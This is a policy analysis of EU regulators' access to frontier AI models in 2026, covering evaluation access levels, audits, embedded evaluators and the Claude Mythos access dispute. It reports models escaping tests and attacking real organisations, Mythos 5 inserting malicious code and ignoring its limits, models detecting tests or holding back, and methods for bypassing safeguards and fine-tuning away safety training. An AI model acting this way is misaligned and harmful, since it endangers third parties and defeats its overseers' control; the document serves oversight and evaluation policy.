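The incidents of summer 2026 will probably test the dispute over unreleased models before any withheld model does. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission told journalists that the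 Act had required a report of that escape too.

Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was still unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Both companies sell other models to Europeans, so they have reason to answer the AI Office's questions even if they doubt that they must. If they cooperate fully, the investigation could end without settling this question, and the next company to withhold a model could still argue that the AI Office has no right to see it.

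## What evaluating, auditing and learning from a model require

How much a jurisdiction loses when it loses access to a model depends on whether it wanted to evaluate, audit or learn from the model. Evaluators need access to the model in a form that shows what it can do. Auditors need the company's documents, logs and staff. Officials who want to learn how the technology affects their country need people there to use it. Selling a model in a jurisdiction helps most with learning and very little with auditing, and it gives evaluators only the shallowest kind of access.

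### Levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks access by how much of a model's internals a tester can see.

At the lowest level of access, testers use the same version as paying customers. If they ask it how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the model may not know, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a classifier (a separate program that screens prompts and answers) may have blocked the reply. Testers often can't tell which. The reason matters because users keep finding prompts that get round refusals, but no prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks. Limits on customer requests can also stop testers from repeating a test enough times to get a reliable result. Testing at this level also starts only after the model has been released to the public.

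A company can instead let testers query a version without safeguards, either a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or the normal model with its classifiers switched off. If this version explains how to make the nerve agent, the testers know that the model has the knowledge, and they can measure how well the safeguards hide it. Some companies also show testers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can help them tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back.

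Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because testers still see only the model's inputs and outputs. That makes rare behaviour hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Grey-box access gives testers partial access to a model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. They can then calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear, though only for answers whose wording they thought of in advance. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden.

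With white-box access, testers can read and change all of the model's internal states while it runs. This helps them look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Someone who can only type prompts will miss it unless they happen to type the trigger. Companies worry that testers could use white-box access to copy their designs, and log-probabilities alone can reveal something about a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce this risk by running the tests on their own servers, so the weights never leave those servers.

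Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. In a week a team can run the tests it already has but can rarely design new ones, so finding no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A regulator that "has access" to a model could therefore have almost any of these things. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic had also released a version with different safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration ENISA had.

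### What evaluators lose when a model is not on sale

When a company sells a closed model, evaluators get the lowest of these levels of access. They need an agreement with the company for access to helpful-only versions, internal states or testing time before release, and a company can make such an agreement with evaluators in a country where it sells nothing.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which can let a customer do a little more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A customer could build something close to a helpful-only model this way, though the provider might treat that as a breach of its terms and may have since blocked the method.

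Shallow access is still worth having, because most evaluators have nothing better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Companies sign agreements with only a few organisations they trust. If OpenAI withheld a model from the EU, an official body with an agreement might lose nothing, but a university group in Warsaw without one would have no way to test the model.

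Access to a released model comes too late to evaluate some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's business is this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the model that played the largest confirmed part in the break-in was unreleased, so no customer in any country could have tested it.

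### Substitutes for a model on sale

The simplest substitute for direct access is an account held abroad. A European regulator that doesn't want to break a provider's terms could pay a university in a country where the model is on sale to run its tests. Most tests of what the model can do should give the same results a local customer would get. The regulator would depend on the foreign team's schedule and skills, and the provider could close the account.

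Evaluators who have a model's weights have permanent white-box access and can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's newer estimate is four months, which makes open models much better stand-ins for closed ones. An evaluator in Brussels can use an open model to learn roughly what closed models could do a few months ago, and to practise evaluation methods.

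But testing one company's open model tells evaluators nothing about another company's safeguards. Companies that publish weights often keep the training data and code private, and the largest models need expensive chips to run. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those offered the specialised processors that AI uses. EU countries can get the hardware, but many others would struggle.

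A licence can stop researchers from evaluating an open model. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Outside researchers could do that assessment, but the Llama 4 licence excludes those who live in the EU. Researchers there would have to work on another open model or join a team based elsewhere.

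A jurisdiction can also rely on other governments' tests. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the American and British government bodies that test advanced models. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph reports that its members are developing shared evaluation methods and documentation standards.

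Knowing how London tests a model is less useful than having the results. But an institute that gets a model under a voluntary agreement has to keep the company's trust, so it may be unable to pass on the details. Governments can also change their minds about sharing. The American government, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, might not let its institute send Brussels a full account of what such models can do.

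Independent evaluators publish more. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Any regulator can read the findings, which cover models that were not on sale in any country. But METR chose to study whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their makers' wishes. A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Polish about medicines won't find the answer there.

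### What an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it.

The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that have an interest in the work because they would do the audits.

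Auditing can depend on evidence that customers never see, whether or not a model is on sale. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by another team at Anthropic. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Later, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

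Internal documents can change an auditor's conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company's central estimate was a speed-up of slightly less than two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which would have been much harder to conclude from the public report.

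### What a sale in the EU adds

The AI Act requires companies that sell a model in the EU to publish one document, a summary of the training data. OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, and the summary lists 3 September as the date OpenAI placed the model on the EU market. The summary is online, so people in the United States and Brazil can read it too.

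According to the seven-page summary, OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top brackets on the EU's form and have no upper limit, so the real amounts could be several times larger. The data includes web pages that OpenAI's crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, some user conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic data from earlier models such as GPT-5.6.

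An auditor could check a few of these statements against the company's records, but it would be hard to check much from outside. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify which of its many editions it used. The form asks for the most relevant websites crawled, and OpenAI answers with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't tell from these answers whether OpenAI trained on its archive.

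Other companies' summaries have the same faults. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searched for all the summaries just after the AI Office's powers began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 and thought another 20 were missing. It graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. MiniMax seemed to be the only Chinese provider that had published a summary.

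AIAL calls its analysis preliminary, and the figure of 20 rests partly on judgement. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary may cover both if OpenAI built Sol from Luna, but AIAL could not tell whether it was built that way. OpenAI avoided this confusion with GPT-6 Astra by stating that it is not a modification of an earlier model and that its summary also covers the model's later releases.

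An auditor would lose little evidence if a company withheld a model from the EU and published no summary of its training data. Authors and publishers would lose more, because they have no auditor working for them and can learn from even a vague summary which crawler to block.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the purpose is to let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. This covers most of the access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

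Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in detail, so they make the best comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
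| People and time | Six people, with no end date announced | A team that OpenAI approved, for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, roughly as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety documents |
| Getting more information | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI decides on each request |
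| Payment from the company | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluators can tell the public about these limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected their conclusions |

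The METR column draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), which describes the redaction terms more fully.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible partners, but agreed that it had not kept the pledge.

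OpenAI's terms vary between partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, testing and internal use. They will look for signs that a model tries to undermine the company's control over it or its successors. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, so the pilot's six weeks may not reflect what OpenAI eventually allows.

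Anthropic gave METR deeper access, but readers have seen little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although it had announced narrower categories three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed to those terms before the new arrangement began. METR was allowed to tell readers that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

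Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

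According to IT之家, METR takes no money from AI companies or their staff. It has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. This is some evidence that METR is independent, but it can only report what it finds and cannot compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a release.

Governments have also run into this limit. On 27 November 2026 a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic refused even though it sells Claude in the UK and works with the country's AI Security Institute.

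The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position, because a company that sells models in the EU risks a fine if it refuses such a request. Market presence matters to an audit mainly because it creates this risk, since the product itself contains nothing an auditor needs.

### Learning from local use

Regulatory learning is the hardest of the three capacities to replace, because it depends on what local people do with a model. Someone has to ask a chatbot about Estonian sick pay, in Estonian, to find out how well it answers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training data has "substantial representation across EU official languages", but doesn't give a share for any of the 24.

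An evaluator with a foreign account could test how well the model handles Estonian, but would need local users to find out which questions Estonians ask and how often they act on a wrong answer. Some users complain to a regulator, hospitals and schools report incidents, and local academics study what happened. Officials who handle these cases gradually learn which problems are common and which companies respond.

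People in a blocked country may use the model anyway, but regulators learn less from them, partly because someone who got round a block has a good reason not to report a problem to the authorities. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to informal channels that nobody can audit. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools, though these were bans by employers, not by countries. More relevant is Bao and colleagues' finding that scientists used ChatGPT more in blocked countries.

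### The case for waiting

A jurisdiction might reasonably choose to learn more slowly. If it waits, people elsewhere discover a product's faults and suffer the harm, and the company fixes them before the product arrives. Meanwhile, regulators can read about the failures. Věra Jourová's willingness to accept products half a year late fits this view.

Suppose that a fault harms one user in 100,000 each month, and that the company finds and fixes it two months after launch. A country with five million users would avoid about 100 cases by waiting two months, but those five million people would go without the product during that time. Waiting a third month would prevent no more harm from that fault. If the fault appears only when people write in the local language, waiting prevents none of the harm, because the first cases happen after the local launch.

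Italy's experience gives some support to waiting. The Garante learned of the ChatGPT data breach from the press, and could have done so even if no Italian subscribers had been at risk. But it could hardly have demanded a detailed explanation from a company that held no Italians' data.

Companies also publish some useful accounts of their failures. OpenAI described a security test in which a faulty set-up gave its models internet access they weren't supposed to have. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. After reading this, a regulator anywhere could ask how companies isolate their tests. But regulators who wait for such accounts learn only what companies choose to publish, and companies have less reason to publish failures that make them look careless.

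Waiting also doesn't protect a country from other people's use of a model. Claude Mythos 5 has never been on general sale, so every country was in effect already waiting. Yet The Next Web reports that the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a code library used by programmers all over the world, during a faulty test.

Lessons from other countries can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. When a product reaches a country late, reports about the launch version may describe something that no longer exists. Local experience goes out of date just as fast, but a regulator with local users keeps getting more of it.

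Waiting also works only if another jurisdiction uses the model first. Estonia could learn from Germany, but the EU as a whole has fewer places to learn from. It would learn little from American experience about how a model behaves in Hungarian, or in a health service that works very differently from the American one.

Delaying a consumer product by a few weeks or months to reduce early harms therefore seems reasonable, particularly if the regulator uses the time to prepare, but an indefinite absence is much harder to defend.

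### Staff to use the access

Access is of little use without people who know how to use it. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator can hire outside experts for some of this work, but its own officials still have to judge whether a test was sound, and they learn to do that largely by running tests.

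The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Christoph, writing in May 2026, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count exactly the same jobs, but if they do, the AI Office has less than a quarter of the recommended staff and would have to add more than 30 people a year to reach the target.

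METR has six evaluators embedded at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six assigned to OpenAI for four months. If the AI Office divided its whole team of 36 into groups of six, it could examine six companies at once, but nobody would be left to read the answers to the dozens of information requests it sent in August 2026 or to check whether the training-data summaries are accurate.

The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. Demand for them is also growing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. A public body that pays civil-service salaries will have trouble competing for the same people.

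A shortage of staff probably limits the EU's oversight more than a lack of access to models does. GovAI found that every public release by the four main developers in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU on time. But a staff of 36 could examine only a few of those models closely.

| Capacity | What a jurisdiction loses if a model is not on sale there | Substitute | Weakness of the substitute |
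|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a closed model | Ordinary accounts, which most academics and small groups depend on | An agreement with the company, a partner abroad, or results from foreign institutes and independent evaluators | The company chooses who gets in, and foreign testers choose the questions |
| Evaluation of an open-weight model | Lawful white-box access, if the licence excludes local people | A team based elsewhere, or a different open model | Results for one model may not hold for another |
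| Audit | A vague training-data summary, and leverage over the company if it sells nothing else there | Public reports by embedded evaluators | The company can redact the evidence and end the access |
| Regulatory learning | Complaints, local incident reports, studies of local use, and practice for officials | Reports of failures elsewhere | Companies publish selectively, and foreign users reveal little about local languages and services |

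## Claude Mythos and the EU, April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in April 2026. The UK published its own test results within a week, but EU officials, who were eager to test the model themselves, had to rely on substitutes for five months. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access. Anthropic never cited EU regulation as the reason for the delay.

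### The restricted release in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill, so Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix their flaws first, while it developed safeguards strong enough for a wider release.

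Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also briefed the American and British governments and published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anyone in Europe could read the card, but it was Anthropic's account of its own model.

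On 13 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's hardest security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three out of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

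The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

Most other European governments had much less information. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office spoke regularly with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had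 discussed Mythos.

### Requests and offers in May

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to the model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, adds that Washington had so far opposed giving it to more organisations on security grounds. If so, Anthropic and the Commission could not have settled the matter by themselves.

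The Next Web reports that in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Their letter warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

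Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, did attend. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports her reminder that the Office would have jurisdiction over Anthropic from 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. Regnier said more bluntly that the Commission would use those powers to get access to Mythos if it needed to.

In the week of 11 May, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own restricted model for security work. The plan covered the AI Office, national governments and businesses and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the company's talks, said companies like OpenAI "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Schaefer wrote on 12 May that OpenAI had already shared the model, but LaCasse described talks about an offer, so it is unclear how soon EU officials could use it.

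Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos in person, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which would have to meet its security requirements before getting the model.

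ENISA therefore had an offer but did not yet have access to the model. The two sides still had to agree how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side, a source told Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. That requirement seems fair, since anyone who stole access to Mythos through ENISA would have a powerful hacking tool. It also left some of the remaining work to the EU.

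### The American export control

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, was available only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic planned to add more partners "in consultation with the US government".

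Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both versions, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. It later reported that weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, had found the same flaws.

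The order also cut off the US National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Nextgov put the number of partners at around 100.

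The administration lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the Mythos or Fable models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. The formal ban had ended, and Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, but it was still coordinating with the US government about access for its other partners, at home and abroad (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Also on 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*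 (2026).

The export control was in force for only 18 of the 156 days between the April announcement and the September confirmation. The offer to ENISA became public on 1 June, 55 days after the announcement, and the confirmation came 72 days after the government lifted the order. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could apparently still have given ENISA Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model that existed when it made the offer. Giving a similar model to foreign officials during that dispute would have been risky, however.

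### Access in September, and a newer model

Anthropic appeared before the Parliament committee on 14 July, but sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of the head of policy the committee had requested. Lexie White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg welcomed the company's talks with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Sioli told the hearing that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI included a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users.

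The AI Office's powers began on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a week earlier.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026; Abdullahi, *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, 2026). At launch, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations and again wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others, including foreign ones.

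The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had also excluded the UK, by not letting its AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relay that report, and both describe it as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. The report is consistent with Anthropic's statement that only American organisations had the model.

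| Model | Release in 2026 | UK's AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, chosen organisations | Published its results on 13 April | No access by 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, chosen organisations | Had tested it by July | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations | No test before release, according to the Financial Times | No access by 11 September |
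| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, general release | Tested it in the week of release | ENISA had access within about a week |

On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme for security professionals, with three levels of access that all include Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members were to move to the "Specialized Access" level. If ENISA joined Glasswing as planned, it should now be able to get access to the newer model, about a month after the American organisations.

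### Why EU regulation does not explain the wait

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission blamed EU regulation, and their accounts are compatible. Anthropic said it limited access because of the danger of misuse, the security of each partner and, from June, the need to coordinate with the US government. The Commission said that Anthropic kept talking to it but was slow to hand over the model, and that an American ban then got in the way.

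Fable 5 is the best evidence that EU rules were not a hidden cause of Europe's lack of access to Mythos. Anthropic released it everywhere on 9 June, although the GDPR and the AI Act apply to it too. A company trying to avoid those laws would have started by withholding the version with millions of potential European customers. Most American companies could not get Mythos either. In April, The Decoder likewise saw little sign of overregulation and blamed Europe's shortage of computing capacity, investment, leading AI companies and skilled evaluators.

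EU regulation could still have mattered in a way that neither side would mention. Giving a model to a body that will soon be able to fine the company is riskier than giving it to AISI, which cannot. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best testers while avoiding leaks and "bureaucratic drag". It may be relevant that Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, and not to the AI Office. But OpenAI included the AI Office in its offer, so the prospect of enforcement did not deter every company.

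### What EU bodies missed and how they managed

Without access to the model, EU officials could not check Anthropic's claims, and people outside the company disagreed about them. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). European banks also had to wait to scan their own software with Mythos Preview, while leading American banks already could, which hurt Europe's defences more than its oversight.

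Buying Fable 5 would not have let European testers examine the hacking abilities that worried their governments, because Opus 4.8 would have answered their questions about hacking instead. Europeans could use nearly everything else the model could do. Anthropic reported that its classifiers were not triggered in more than 95% of sessions, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5.

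EU officials did have good second-hand evidence. Sioli told the May hearing that the AI Office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities", though it had not been able to test the model. AISI's results helped address the concern about exaggeration, since AISI is a government body with no product to sell. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

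A ministry could plan around figures like these without using Mythos. The Commission's Despina Spanou told the hearing that the priority was to apply existing EU cybersecurity laws. One of them, the NIS2 directive, sets security duties for essential services, and six of the 27 member states had not yet written it into national law. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, added that companies were already fixing their flaws with weaker AI models. Both points would have been just as sound if ENISA had had access to Mythos from the start.

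Reading other people's results is a poor substitute for experience, though, as an accident at AISI shows. Although AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, it discovered in July that models had acted against real people outside its security tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. Nobody came to harm. AISI published an incident report, tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and then investigated why the model had ignored its limits (AISI, 2026).

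The accident supports Anthropic's caution about who gets the model, because a careless tester can do damage. It is also a reason to start testing early, because ENISA's staff will find the weaknesses in their own set-up only by running tests. They began at least two months after the British, with a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

The delay matters less if other models soon catch up. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and EU officials could eventually have tested one of those. But the restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start, and the EU's cybersecurity agency spent most of that head start waiting for access.

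### Who gets to test a model

One explanation for the UK's advantage is that companies give access to testers they trust. By April AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. It was also useful to the companies. In a brief test before Fable 5 came out, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The other outside testers had not managed this. Law called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" by comparison.

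Trust cannot explain why AISI reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September, since AISI was no less skilled than it had been in June. The July accident might have made Anthropic more cautious, but the company said it was limiting access to American organisations, not to organisations without accidents. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra that same week, so the accident had not deterred every developer.

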